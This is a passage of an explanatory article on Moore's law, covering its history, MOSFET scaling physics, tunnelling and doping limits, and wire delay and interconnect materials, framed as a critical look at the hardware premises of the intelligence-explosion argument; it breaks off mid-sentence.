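# Moore's law, the physics of small transistors and the case for an intelligence explosion

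## What is Moore's law, and what argument about AI rests on it?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on an economical computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which has been about two years since the late 1970s. Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published the first version in 1965. Engineers kept roughly to that pace for half a century, increasingly by making transistors smaller, and computing became cheaper and faster to a degree that few other industries have matched. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) take that record, and the physics behind it, as a reason to expect AI progress to speed up sharply. Their argument has several steps, only some of which concern chips.

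### Switches on silicon

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Nearly all modern chips use a kind called the MOSFET, short for metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor. *Moore's Law, past and future*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, describes a MOSFET as a channel of silicon with a contact at each end, a thin insulating layer over the channel, and an electrode, the gate, on top. The voltage on the gate controls how much current flows between the two contacts, called the source and the drain, so one electrical signal can turn another on or off.

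Switches can do logic because the output of one can drive the gate of the next. Two switches in series pass current only when both are on, which is the logical operation "and". Two in parallel pass current when at least one is on, which is "or". A few more can add binary digits, and a pair in which each switch keeps the other on or off can store one. In *Keynote Transcript*, a speech to a conference of circuit engineers, Moore (2003) recalled that one of the first integrated circuits his company built was a storage circuit of this sort, with four transistors and six resistors.

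An integrated circuit, or chip, is a complete circuit on a single piece of silicon. Manufacturers print many copies on a thin disc, called a wafer, which they then cut into rectangular pieces called dies. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) compared the business to real estate and said the price of finished silicon had stayed at about a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had worked in the industry. If the price per acre stays nearly constant, fitting twice as many transistors on an acre roughly halves the price of each one.

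Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first microprocessor on a single chip, had 2,300 transistors and handled four binary digits at a time. By 2023, the latest processors had more than 10 billion transistors, according to McKenzie (2023). With more transistors, a designer can make a processor that handles longer numbers in one step, keeps more memory close to the arithmetic, and runs many calculations at once. AI computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs per second, and FLOP/J is the number it performs per joule of energy.

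### The forecast of 1965

In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, and the magazine *Electronics* asked him to forecast the next ten years of the components business. Integrated circuits then cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and the military bought most of them. Moore wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would become the cheap way to make electronics, so in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) he looked at the cost per component rather than per chip. A component is any transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor, as he explained in *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995).

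Two effects pull that cost in opposite directions. With more components on a chip, the maker spreads the cost of the silicon and the package more thinly. But every added component is one more thing that can fail, so the yield, the share of chips that work, goes down. A simple model (it is not in Moore's article) shows where the balance lies. Suppose a chip costs C to make and carries N components, and each component works with probability p, independently of the rest. The cost per component on a working chip is then

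C / (N × p^N)

and it is lowest when N = −1/ln p, which is roughly one divided by the chance that a component fails. If one component in 50 fails, the cheapest chip has about 50 components. Cut the failure rate tenfold and the cheapest chip has about 500, each at about a tenth of the cost.

Critics of integrated circuits used the same kind of arithmetic against them. Moore remembered that Fairchild was making transistors at yields of 10 to 20 percent, and at 20 percent a chip of eight transistors would work about once in 400,000 attempts. In 1965 he answered that no fundamental obstacle prevented yields of 100 percent, and that firms would make the engineering effort to raise them when it was profitable.

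Moore estimated that in 1965 components were cheapest to make on a chip that held 50 of them. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and he extended the trend to about 1,000 components by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He also expected each component to cost a tenth as much to make by 1970. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so he was predicting a roughly thousandfold increase in a decade. The evidence was thin, because Moore had drawn his line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

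Moore's forecast did not depend on smaller transistors, because he calculated that 65,000 components would fit on about a quarter of a square inch at dimensions manufacturers could already achieve. He mentioned shrinking only when he discussed heat, noting that smaller dimensions let a circuit run faster for the same power per unit area. This was an early statement of what engineers now call Dennard scaling.

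### The revision of 1975

Ten years later Moore checked the forecast against the chips that firms had actually built. The count had in fact doubled about every year, which meant growth of about 65,000-fold since 1959. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided this growth into three causes:

- Larger dies contributed a factor of about 20.
- Finer dimensions contributed about 32. Line widths went from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 micrometres in 1975, and the number of components that fit in a given area grows with the square of the reduction.
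- "Device and circuit cleverness" contributed the remaining factor of about 100. Designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate one component from another.

Moore expected dies to keep growing and dimensions to keep shrinking, but he saw limited room for further gains from clever design. The newest chip in his data was a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory, which packs its active parts almost edge to edge, and he judged that better packing could add at most another factor of four. Without that source of growth, he wrote, the number of components on a chip might double every two years by the end of the decade.

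Moore's estimate of a doubling every two years was rough. Larger dies and finer dimensions together account for a factor of 640, a little more than nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore later explained that he had rounded the share of cleverness up to half of all progress for simplicity, and losing half of the progress doubles the interval from one year to two. He also expected annual doubling to last five more years because he had seen denser CCD memories in Intel's laboratory. Those memories failed as products because radiation from their packaging erased bits, and the slower pace began at once. The Computer History Museum attributes the revision to the addition of microprocessors, which were less dense than memories, to the data. Moore's 1975 paper, which is better evidence of his reasoning, attributes the slowdown to the end of gains from cleverness.

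If Moore was right that clever design had little more to contribute, chips could keep growing in complexity only through bigger dies and smaller features. From then on, the physics of small transistors mattered far more to Moore's law than it had in 1965.

### Where 18 months comes from, and what else goes by the name

The 18-month doubling that many people know as Moore's law describes computer performance, while Moore's own numbers were about component counts. "I never said 18 months," Moore told his audience in 2003, and he credited the number to David House, a colleague at Intel. In a passage reproduced in *Moore on Moore*, Moore recounts House's reasoning that the number of transistors was doubling every two years and the transistors were also getting faster, so computer performance should double every 18 months. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) reported the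 same distinction. House's estimate was close to the record of Intel's processors, which had doubled in performance about every 20 months since 1971.

Small differences in the doubling interval compound. Over ten years, doubling every year gives a factor of about 1,000, doubling every 18 months gives about 100, and doubling every two years gives 32.

Performance is one of several quantities to which people have extended the name "Moore's law". Moore observed that people came to use it for almost anything in the industry that plots as a straight line on semilogarithmic paper, meaning that it grows by a constant percentage each year. At least five of these quantities matter to the argument about AI.

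| Quantity | What it measures | Why it can move separately |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | Switches on one chip | A larger die raises it with no change in the transistors |
| Density | Switches per square millimetre | It can rise while each switch runs no faster |
| Speed | Operations per second, such as FLOP/s | It depends on the chip's design and on software as well as on transistors |
| Energy per operation | Joules for each operation, the inverse of FLOP/J | A lower supply voltage reduces it even at the same size |
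| Cost per operation | Money for each operation, including the chip and its electricity | Factory costs, demand and power prices all affect it |

People use "Moore's law" to describe several quantities, which have changed at different rates. In figures Moore presented in 2003, the number of transistors the industry shipped had grown by about 80 percent a year over some 35 years, and the average price of a transistor had dropped from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar. Processor performance had grown by about 50 percent a year since 1971. The power a processor drew had also risen, to about that of a fairly bright light bulb. A report that "Moore's law" continues or has ended may therefore be right about one of these quantities and wrong about another.

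### An observation that became a target

Physics limits what engineers can build, but no law of nature requires a doubling every two years. The pace depends on how hard engineers try and how much their employers spend. In *Gordon E. Moore*, an interview with Gibbs (1997) for *Scientific American*, Moore said the law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy because firms knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the work. He estimated that the industry was then spending $20 to $30 billion a year on research.

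Intel also had reason to promote the curve, because its suppliers of materials and manufacturing equipment had to be ready on the same schedule. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, this is why Moore and his associates publicised the law so heavily and set up national and international roadmaps, which set out what the industry should develop and by when. Mollick (2006) points out that firms turn the law's predictions into production goals, and that meeting those goals then appears to confirm the law.

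One episode suggests that competition strongly affected the pace of Moore's law. For years the industry had introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years. Moore wrote that once firms recognised this pattern, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of their rivals, and dimensions began to shrink faster. The historical trend is therefore hard to extrapolate, because it reflects the money and rivalry of a particular period as well as what was physically possible. Moore himself liked to use wafer sizes to show the danger of careless extrapolation. The growth of wafers up to 1975 implied that they would be 57 inches across by 2000, when the industry was only just moving to 12 inches.

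### The argument about AI

*Moore's Law, past and future* distinguishes three senses of "Moore's law". The strict sense concerns transistors on a chip, a looser one concerns computing power and its cost, and a very broad one is the idea that technology in general changes faster and faster. This last sense supports talk of a coming "singularity", when machines more intelligent than people would drive change too fast for people to follow.

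A more exact term for the central idea is an intelligence explosion: a period of very rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI systems that improve AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described one in 1965, the same year as Moore's article. The case for expecting it on the strength of computer hardware also uses the phrase "order of magnitude", which means a factor of ten, so that three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand. In its plainest form the case runs like this:

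1. Shrinking transistors improves computing for physical reasons. A smaller switch takes up less area, and it can also switch faster and use less energy.
2. Physics leaves much room. Today's computers are still orders of magnitude away from the limits that physical law sets on computation.
3. More computing yields more capable AI. Developers can train larger systems, run more copies of them and try more experiments.
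4. Capable AI speeds up the improvement of computing, by helping to design chips, the processes that make them and the programs that run on them.
5. So progress accelerates. Better computing produces better AI, which produces better computing sooner than human engineers would have managed alone.

Physics can largely settle the claim about shrinking, because the laws of electricity and quantum mechanics determine how a switch of a given size and material behaves. Whether a better switch leads to cheaper computing also depends on economics, because of the cost and yield issues that Moore examined in 1965. The claim about remaining room is also a matter of physics, but in a more limited way, because a physical limit only establishes what no machine can do. Engineers cannot learn from it how to build a machine that comes close to the limit, or what such a machine would cost.

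AI researchers have to train systems and measure them to find out whether more computing yields more capable AI. Whether AI will speed up computing is a question partly for AI research and partly for economics. The answer depends on how much of the work of improving a chip is thinking that an AI could do, and how much is building factories, running slow experiments and waiting for equipment.

The word "accelerates" in the conclusion is ambiguous. A quantity that doubles every two years gains more each year than the year before, but its growth rate stays at 41 percent a year. An intelligence explosion requires the doubling time itself to shorten, and AI to be the cause. Discussions of Moore's law often conflate the claims that computing has improved, that its improvement is speeding up, and that AI could contribute to the improvement. Moore's two papers are evidence that computing improved,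 but his 1975 paper forecast that the improvement would slow, with the doubling time lengthening from one year to two.

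## Why do smaller transistors switch faster and use less energy?

Smaller transistors are faster and use less energy because the electric field inside a MOSFET keeps its pattern when engineers shrink the device and lower its voltages in the same proportion. Electrons then move at the same speed, but they travel a shorter distance, and fewer have to move. Moore mentioned the effect in 1965, and a group at IBM worked out the full set of scaling rules between 1970 and 1974.

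### How a gate opens a channel

Pure silicon conducts poorly, so manufacturers dope it by adding a small number of atoms of another element. Each phosphorus atom contributes an electron that is free to move, which makes the silicon n-type. Each boron atom takes up an electron and leaves a hole, a gap that moves through the crystal like a positive charge, which makes the silicon p-type. In one common kind of MOSFET, the source and drain are n-type and the silicon between them is p-type. With no voltage on the gate, almost no current flows because the p-type silicon has hardly any free electrons.

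A positive voltage on the gate changes this in two stages. First, the gate's electric field passes through the insulator and pushes holes away from the surface of the silicon. The negatively charged boron atoms cannot move, so they form a depletion region, which has charge but no carriers. If the voltage rises further, the field draws electrons from the source into a very thin layer just under the insulator. This layer is the channel, which connects the source to the drain. The gate voltage at which it forms is the threshold voltage.

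Gauss's law, one of Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism, relates the field to the charge that produces it: the total field passing out through any closed surface is proportional to the charge inside. In a device this small the voltages change slowly compared with the time light takes to cross it. Magnetic effects therefore hardly matter, and the field is simply the slope of a potential φ, measured in volts. Gauss's law then takes the form of Poisson's equation:

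∇²φ = −ρ/ε

Here ρ is the charge per unit volume and ε is a constant of the material. The term ∇²φ is the sum of the potential's second derivatives in the three directions of space, and it measures how quickly the potential's slope changes from place to place. In the depletion region, ρ is the charge of one electron times the number of boron atoms per unit volume, so engineers set it when they choose the doping.

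### The scaling step

One way to shrink a working transistor is to divide every length, including the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage by a factor k greater than one, and to multiply the doping by k.

The potential on the left side of Poisson's equation is now k times smaller, but its second derivative is k times larger, because taking it divides by length twice and every length is k times shorter. The charge density ρ on the right side also grows by a factor of k, because each unit of volume holds k times as many dopant atoms. The equation therefore still holds, and its solution is the old potential shrunk to the new dimensions, with every value divided by k. The field is a voltage divided by a distance, and both have shrunk by the same factor, so the field at each corresponding point is unchanged.

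The extra doping is there to keep the depletion regions in proportion. One of these regions surrounds the drain and another surrounds the source, and if the two meet, current flows whatever the gate does. Engineers call this punch-through. For a voltage V, doping N and electron charge q, Poisson's equation gives the thickness of a depletion region as

W = √(2εV / qN)

Dividing the voltage V by k and multiplying the doping concentration N by k reduces the depletion width W by a factor of k. Without the extra doping, W would shrink only by a factor of √k. A channel five times shorter would then have depletion regions only about 2.2 times thinner, and they might touch.

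### What follows for speed and energy

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how this affects a circuit.

- Capacitance falls by k. The gate and the channel are two plates with an insulator between them, and the capacitance of such a pair is εA/d, where A is the area and d the separation. The area falls by k² and the separation by k.
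- Current falls by k. The charge on each unit of channel area is the capacitance per unit area times the voltage, and these change in opposite directions and cancel. The electrons feel the same field and so move at the same speed. Only the width of the channel has changed, and it is k times narrower.
- Delay falls by k. To switch the next gate, a transistor must supply a charge equal to capacitance times voltage, which is now k² times smaller. It does so with a current k times smaller.
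- Power per circuit falls by k², because power is voltage times current.
- Power per unit area stays the same. Each circuit uses k² times less power, but k² times as many fit in the same space.
- Energy per switch falls by k³. Charging and emptying a capacitance C at voltage V turns CV² of energy into heat. C contributes one factor of k and the square of the voltage contributes two.

Capacitance matters so much because it is an unwanted but unavoidable result of building a transistor. According to an explainer on the electronics site Hackaday, any two conductors that face each other form a capacitor, which the circuit has to charge and discharge as it switches.

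The table shows k = 1.4 because that shrink halves a transistor's area and so gives the doubling in Moore's law. It also shows k = 5 and the effect of shrinking the lengths without lowering the voltage.

| Quantity | Lengths and voltages divided by k | k = 1.4 | k = 5 | Lengths only divided by k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits per unit area | k² | 2.0 | 25 | k² |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 | 0.2 | 1/k² |
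| Power per circuit | 1/k² | 0.51 | 0.04 | k |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 | 1 | k³ |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 0.36 | 0.008 | 1/k |

With k = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many circuits. Each circuit has about 0.7 times the old delay, draws half the power and uses about a third of the energy per switch. The whole chip draws the same power as before and can do about 2.7 times as much switching each second. If a shrink like this comes every two years and the designer can use all the extra circuits, performance doubles about every 16 or 17 months, which is close to House's estimate of 18 months.

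These figures describe the transistors. The wires between them do not speed up in the same way.

### From the rule to the factory

The IBM group set out to make a memory chip that would fill the gap between slow, cheap disks and fast, expensive main memory. The target was a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousandth of what main memory then cost. Dale Critchlow, who managed the department, recalled in *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) that the design called for features of about one micrometre, a fifth the size of those in existing devices. He and Robert Dennard decided to scale down a transistor they already understood. They kept the electric field constant because a device under the same field as the old one should be just as reliable.

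The group compared two transistors. The original had a channel 5 micrometres long and an insulator 100 nanometres (nm) thick, and ran at 20 volts. For the second, they divided all three numbers by five, to 1 micrometre, 20 nm and 4 volts. The measured currents followed the scaling rules very closely. When Dennard presented the result at a conference in 1972, people laughed at the 20 nm insulator, because many engineers thought 100 nm was near the practical limit.

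The Computer History Museum's *1974* mentions a 1962 analysis of scaling by Thomas Stanley of RCA, but credits the 1974 IBM paper with catching the industry's attention and giving Moore's law a scientific foundation. The paper gave engineers a specification for a smaller transistor, but they still had to find ways to make it. When the IBM group shrank an 8-kilobit memory chip from 3.75 to 1.25 micrometres, existing etching methods could produce single transistors at that size but not a tightly packed array of them. A colleague, Hwa Yu, had to develop a new dry etching process first.

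The industry did not follow the rule faithfully either. Most chips had to work alongside an older family of logic chips that ran on 5 volts, so manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts for at least 15 years while dimensions shrank. The right-hand column of the table shows this constant-voltage scaling, in which power per unit area rises with the cube of k. A fivefold shrink would in theory multiply it by 125. The gain in speed was also smaller than the column shows, because electrons in a strong field approach a top speed. Meindl's survey from the early 1980s, *Ultra Large Scale Integration and Beyond*, described actual practice as a compromise between the two kinds of scaling.

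According to Critchlow, the industry could delay lowering the supply voltage for two reasons. The first 5-volt chips had replaced chips that ran at 10 to 20 volts, so their electric fields were low to begin with. And CMOS, which the industry adopted during this period, draws almost no current except while switching. By the late 1980s heat and reliability had become serious problems, and the supply voltage of leading chips fell from 5 volts to 3.3, then 2.5, then 1.8.

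The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, the heat from ever more transistors would eventually melt the chip. The 5-volt years suggest a weaker claim, because manufacturers kept packing in more transistors for well over a decade without lowering the voltage as Dennard scaling requires. This used up their margin, and they then had to lower the voltage.

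According to the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, the energy of a single switch fell by about five orders of magnitude in nearly four decades. Under ideal Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor's linear dimensions by a factor of about 46 would be enough to produce that drop.

### Why a signal can shrink and a bridge cannot

Most machines become less useful when they shrink, because we use them to carry or produce something, and how much they can carry or produce depends on their size. A bridge at half scale carries about a quarter of the load, since its strength depends on the cross-section of its parts. An engine at half scale has an eighth of the cylinder volume, so it burns about an eighth as much fuel per stroke.

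A logic circuit only has to pass on a yes or a no. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares this to checking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. Half as much sand gives the same answer, and so does half of that. Brooks points out that this doesn't work with milk, because a half-gallon container will never hold a gallon. Energy storage also needs room for the full amount, and Moore made an exception for it in 1965. Shrinking a capacitor lowers its capacitance, which makes it worse at storing charge, but the same loss of capacitance makes a transistor better.

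Digital circuits represent yes and no with different voltages, which must be far enough apart that random disturbances don't turn one into the other. Each logic gate restores the signal by connecting its output to either the full supply voltage or zero, even if it receives a slightly weak "yes". Small errors therefore don't build up along a chain of millions of gates. In an analogue circuit, the exact voltage carries the meaning, so errors pass from one stage to the next.

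The density of components on a chip grows with the square of the manufacturing precision. Brooks calculates that after 25 doublings in density, manufacturing equipment has to be about 5,800 times more precise, but a chip of the same size holds more than 33 million times as many components.

Richard Feynman made the general case for miniaturization before Moore did. In a December 1959 lecture to the American Physical Society, printed as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), he asked how little matter is needed to store one bit of information. He allowed a cube of 5 × 5 × 5 atoms per bit, in case some atoms wandered off, and estimated that all the books in the world held about 10¹⁵ bits. At roughly 100 atoms per bit, that information would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide, about the size of the smallest speck of dust the eye can see. DNA in living cells uses about 50 atoms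 per bit, which showed that such densities were possible.

For comparison, Feynman considered how far a car could be shrunk. If its parts must be accurate to 0.0004 inches, and a builder can control errors down to about ten atoms, the car can be made about 4,000 times smaller, or one millimetre long. It might run, but it would be too small to carry anyone.

Feynman then turned to computers, which in 1959 filled rooms. He proposed wires 10 or 100 atoms across and circuits a few thousand ångströms wide (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), and saw nothing in the laws of physics to prevent making the elements far smaller. He suggested that computers with millions of times as many elements would be different in kind, able to make judgments and perhaps to recognise a face, which no machine of the time could do reliably.

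The lecture is good evidence about storage, because Feynman did the arithmetic and had a working example in biology, but it is weaker evidence about switches. A cube of 125 atoms only has to stay in place to hold a bit, while a transistor has to control a current, and Feynman did not calculate how small such a device could be. He told his audience that he did not know a practical way to build one.

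### How small could a transistor be?

In the 1960s Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, was studying tunnelling, the quantum effect by which electrons pass through a thin barrier that would stop them under classical physics. He also consulted for Fairchild, where he talked with Gordon Moore once a week. Mead told Courtland in *Q&A* that Moore asked him whether tunnelling would limit the size of a transistor. Mead said it certainly would, and Moore asked how small that was. The question led Mead and his graduate student Bruce Hoeneisen to calculate the limit. They first presented work on the problem in 1968 and published their numbers in 1972.

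Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, looked for the point at which the requirements of a working transistor begin to conflict. A channel has to be longer than the depletion regions at its two ends combined, or punch-through occurs. Heavier doping makes those regions thinner, but the gate then needs a stronger field to form a channel. Silicon dioxide, the insulator, breaks down somewhat above 6 million volts per centimetre, and Hoeneisen and Mead allowed half that field in a practical device. A lower supply voltage eases these constraints and lets the whole transistor shrink. But the insulator also has to become thinner, and below about 5 nm too many electrons tunnel through it.

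At 2 volts, these conditions gave an insulator 14 nm thick and a channel about 400 nm long, a tenth as long as the shortest channels then in production. At 0.7 volts, the insulator reached its limit of 5 nm, and the shortest channel was 150 nm. Hoeneisen and Mead described that transistor as an extreme case.

Mead later told Courtland that 150 nm was about two orders of magnitude smaller than anybody had thought possible. That would put the expected limit at about 15 micrometres, but the paper reports that manufacturers were already making channels of about 4 micrometres. The paper's published comparison is safer to use, with a factor of ten at 2 volts and somewhat under thirty in the extreme case. Even by that comparison, engineers had far more room to shrink transistors than many of them believed, and they could do it with the materials they already had.

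Engineers passed the extreme case about 27 years later. In 1999 Critchlow described 1.8-volt chips in early manufacture with channels shorter than 150 nm and insulators of about 4 nm, thinner than Hoeneisen and Mead had allowed. Dimensions were below 100 nm by 2006, according to the Computer History Museum. Hoeneisen and Mead underestimated speed by even more. They envisaged chips running at 10 to 30 megahertz, mainly because of heat and of metal atoms that drift along overloaded wires, but experimental processors had reached 1,000 megahertz by 1999. Meindl's estimate from the early 1980s was also too pessimistic. He considered a different mechanism and expected leakage to stop CMOS logic at channels of about 200 nm.

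Both calculations were sound for the devices they described. Hoeneisen and Mead wrote that they were finding the limits of MOS transistors as people then knew them, not the ultimate limits of microelectronics. Engineers later shaped the doping under the gate more precisely and learned to design fast circuits that tolerate more leakage. Such a limit depends on a particular design and on how much margin researchers think prudent, so a better design can move it.

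### What does not shrink

Poisson's equation keeps its form for any scaling factor k, so it doesn't limit how far transistors can shrink. The limits come from quantities that stay the same as everything else shrinks.

The thermal voltage does not shrink with the transistor. Heat keeps electrons in random motion, with a typical energy that corresponds to about 26 millivolts at room temperature. This voltage is k_BT/q, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, unrelated to the scaling factor k. It determines how sharply a transistor turns off. Below the threshold, the current falls by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts or so that the gate voltage drops. A threshold of 0.6 volts allows about ten such steps, so a transistor with its gate at zero passes perhaps a ten-billionth of the current it passes at the threshold. Dividing the threshold by five, as the scaling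 rule requires, leaves only two steps, so the transistor still passes about a hundredth of that current. Critchlow noted that the threshold no longer scaled well at voltages below about 1.5. Cooling lowers the thermal voltage, and the IBM group investigated transistors in liquid nitrogen, but few customers would want a computer that needs it.

The band gap of silicon, the energy needed to free an electron from the bonds of the crystal, is also fixed, at about 1.1 electronvolts. Because of it, a voltage of up to about one volt exists across every boundary between n-type and p-type silicon, even with no supply connected. This built-in voltage adds to V in the formula for the depletion region. It hardly matters with a 20-volt supply, but with a one-volt supply it can be half the total, and the depletion regions no longer shrink in proportion. Hoeneisen and Mead derived their outermost limit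 from this voltage. With the heaviest doping they considered possible, it alone produces a depletion region 10 nm thick, so a channel of their design could never be shorter than about 20 nm.

Atoms also have a fixed size, so engineers' treatment of doping as a smooth distribution of charge in Poisson's equation becomes less accurate as transistors shrink. In Hoeneisen and Mead's 150 nm transistor, a cube of silicon with sides half the channel length contains about 170 dopant atoms. Shrinking the transistor by a factor of k multiplies the doping concentration by k and divides the cube's volume by k³, so the number of dopant atoms in the cube falls by a factor of k². At a channel length of 30 nm, the cube would contain about seven, and chance alone would typically change that number by nearly 40 percent from one transistor to the next.

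## How do wires and light limit miniaturisation?

Shrinking a chip speeds up its transistors but not the wires between them. A thinner wire has more resistance, which cancels the benefit of a shorter path, and a wire that still crosses the whole chip becomes much slower. At a given voltage, sending a bit one millimetre also takes about the same energy however thin the wire is. Light limits how small a chip's features can be, because manufacturers use it to print chips and it cannot form an image much finer than its wavelength.

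### Why a thinner wire is no faster

A wire on a chip carries a signal by filling with charge until the voltage at its far end rises. Resistance limits how fast the charge flows, and capacitance determines how much charge the wire needs, so the delay is roughly the product of the two. For a wire of length L, width w and height h,

R = ρL / (wh) and C = cL

where ρ is now the resistivity of the metal and c is the capacitance per unit length, which hardly changes with size. Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a circuit by k, as in Dennard scaling. A local wire, which connects neighbouring gates, becomes k times shorter, but its cross-section becomes k² times smaller. Its resistance rises by k, its capacitance falls by k, and its delay stays the same. A wire that must still span the chip keeps its length, so its resistance and its delay both rise by k².

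| Quantity | Wire that shrinks with the circuit | Wire of fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | k | k² |
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1 |
| Delay | 1 | k² |
| Delay compared with a gate that is k times faster | k | k³ |
| Energy to charge and empty it, voltage divided by k | 1/k³ | 1/k² |
| Energy to charge and empty it, voltage unchanged | 1/k | 1 |

With k = 1.4, the delay of a wire of fixed length should grow by a factor of about 2.7 relative to gate delay in each generation. In a talk on chip scaling, Horowitz (2000) put the real figure at about two. Manufacturers had reduced the effect by making wires taller relative to their width, replacing aluminium with copper, and using insulators that lower the capacitance.

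Some researchers of the time argued that there was no wire problem, because most wires are local and shrink with the circuit. Ho, Mai and Horowitz accepted much of this in *The Future of Wires* (2001). They projected the delay of wires inside a block of 50,000 gates. Under optimistic assumptions, the wires kept pace with the gates for several generations, and under cautious ones they fell behind by a factor of four over six generations. A design that engineers simply shrink should therefore keep improving. But engineers usually use the freed space to add more circuits, which have to communicate over the same distances as before.

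Doubling the length of a plain wire doubles both its resistance and its capacitance, so the delay quadruples. Designers can break the wire into short segments with amplifiers, called repeaters, between them, so that the delay grows only in proportion to the length. Repeaters take up area and power, and a long wire with repeaters still does not get faster from one generation of chips to the next. Ho and colleagues calculated a delay of about 55 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per millimetre in the technology of 2001, rising to about 80 once features were five times smaller.

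### Copper below 30 nanometres

Resistivity rises in a thin enough wire, although these rules treat it as a constant of the metal. An electron in copper at room temperature travels about 40 nm on average before it scatters, a distance called the mean free path. In a narrower wire, it often hits a surface first. It also scatters at the boundaries between the small crystals, or grains, that make up the copper, and thin wires have smaller grains. When the wire's width is well below the mean free path, resistivity is roughly inversely proportional to the width. The delay of a local wire then increases by a factor of k with each shrink instead of staying constant, and the delay of a fixed-length wire increases by a factor of k³.

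Copper atoms would also drift into the insulator if nothing blocked them, so manufacturers line the trench with a barrier layer before filling it with metal. Ho and colleagues gave the barrier's thickness as 17 nm in 2001, when the narrowest wires were over 200 nm wide. Barriers have since become much thinner, but below a certain thickness they stop working. A wire 15 nm wide with a 2 nm barrier on each side loses more than a quarter of its width to the barrier, which carries little current.

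According to *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026), both problems become critical when the metal pitch, the distance between the centres of adjacent wires, shrinks below 30 nm. The names of process nodes don't reliably indicate this distance. William Dally, chief scientist of the AI chip designer NVIDIA, said in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that the metal pitch had shrunk by a little less than a factor of three between the "28 nm" and "4 nm" nodes, whose names suggest a factor of seven.

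The metal that conducts best in bulk may not make the best thin wire. If a thin wire's resistivity is roughly the bulk resistivity times the mean free path (the average distance an electron travels between collisions), divided by the wire's width, then thinning a wire raises its resistivity less when the metal has a short mean free path. *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026) therefore ranks candidate materials by the product of bulk resistivity and mean free path, and by how strongly their atoms bind, since atoms that stay in place make a more reliable wire.

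Ruthenium conducts worse than copper in bulk but better in very thin layers, and it can do without a barrier, needing only a thin layer to make it stick. *Finite Size Effects in Highly Scaled Ruthenium Interconnects* (2017) notes that researchers had already made ruthenium wires with a cross-section of 33 square nanometres. Molybdenum phosphide may be better still. *Topological Metal MoP Nanowire for Interconnect* (2022) reports nanowires of this compound with lower resistivity than either copper or ruthenium at cross-sections under 1,000 square nanometres. These were laboratory samples, and a factory would have to produce billions of them on every chip. Even a successful replacement for copper would reduce only the extra resistance that comes with thinness. The factor of k² would remain, because it comes from geometry and applies to any metal.

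### How far a signal gets in one clock cycle

Most processors work in step with a clock, and at 5 gigahertz each cycle lasts 200 picoseconds. Light travels 6 centimetres in a vacuum in that time, and no signal can travel farther. Silicon dioxide insulation around a wire slows an electrical signal to about half the vacuum speed of light, so the signal could cover at most about 3 centimetres per cycle. Even at the full vacuum speed of light, a round trip between the processor and main memory 10 centimetres away would take more than three cycles.

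Within a chip, wire resistance limits signal speed more than the speed of light does. A signal on a wire with repeaters takes 55 to 80 picoseconds to travel a millimetre, so it covers only 2.5 to 3.6 millimetres in a cycle and takes seven to ten cycles to cross a chip 25 millimetres wide. Miniaturisation eases the limit set by the speed of light because it brings the parts of a circuit closer together. If lengths and gate delays both fall by a factor of k, light still crosses the circuit in the same number of gate delays.

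Ho and colleagues pointed out that the distance a signal travels in one clock cycle had been falling for a long time, but this had not mattered while the distance was longer than a chip. By 2001 it was becoming shorter, and designers had begun to split processors into parts that exchange data with a delay. The late-1990s Alpha 21264 processor, for example, had two clusters in its unit for whole-number arithmetic, and passing a result from one to the other took an extra cycle. Ho and colleagues expected designers to move to many small processing units on one chip, with explicit communication between them, and AI chips now follow that general pattern.

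### The energy of moving a bit

The capacitance of a wire per millimetre depends on its proportions and not on its size. A coaxial cable, with a central wire of radius a inside a metal sleeve of radius b, shows why. Put a charge λ on each metre of the inner wire. By Gauss's law the field at a distance r is λ/(2πεr), and adding it up from a to b gives a voltage of (λ/2πε) ln(b/a). Capacitance is charge divided by voltage, so per metre it is

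c = 2πε / ln(b/a)

Shrinking the cable divides a and b by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Changing the ratio doesn't help much either, because the capacitance depends only on its logarithm. If the sleeve starts out three times as wide as the wire, a designer would have to make it nine times as wide as the wire to halve the capacitance, and the cable would then take up nine times the area.

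Wires on chips are flatter than coaxial cables but have a similar capacitance per unit length. In *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications*, Miller (2016) gives roughly 1.5 picofarads per centimetre for a coaxial cable about a centimetre thick and roughly 2 for chip wires spaced 80 nm apart, even though the two differ in size by a factor of about 100,000.

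Two picofarads per centimetre is 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. At 0.7 volts, charging and emptying one millimetre of wire turns

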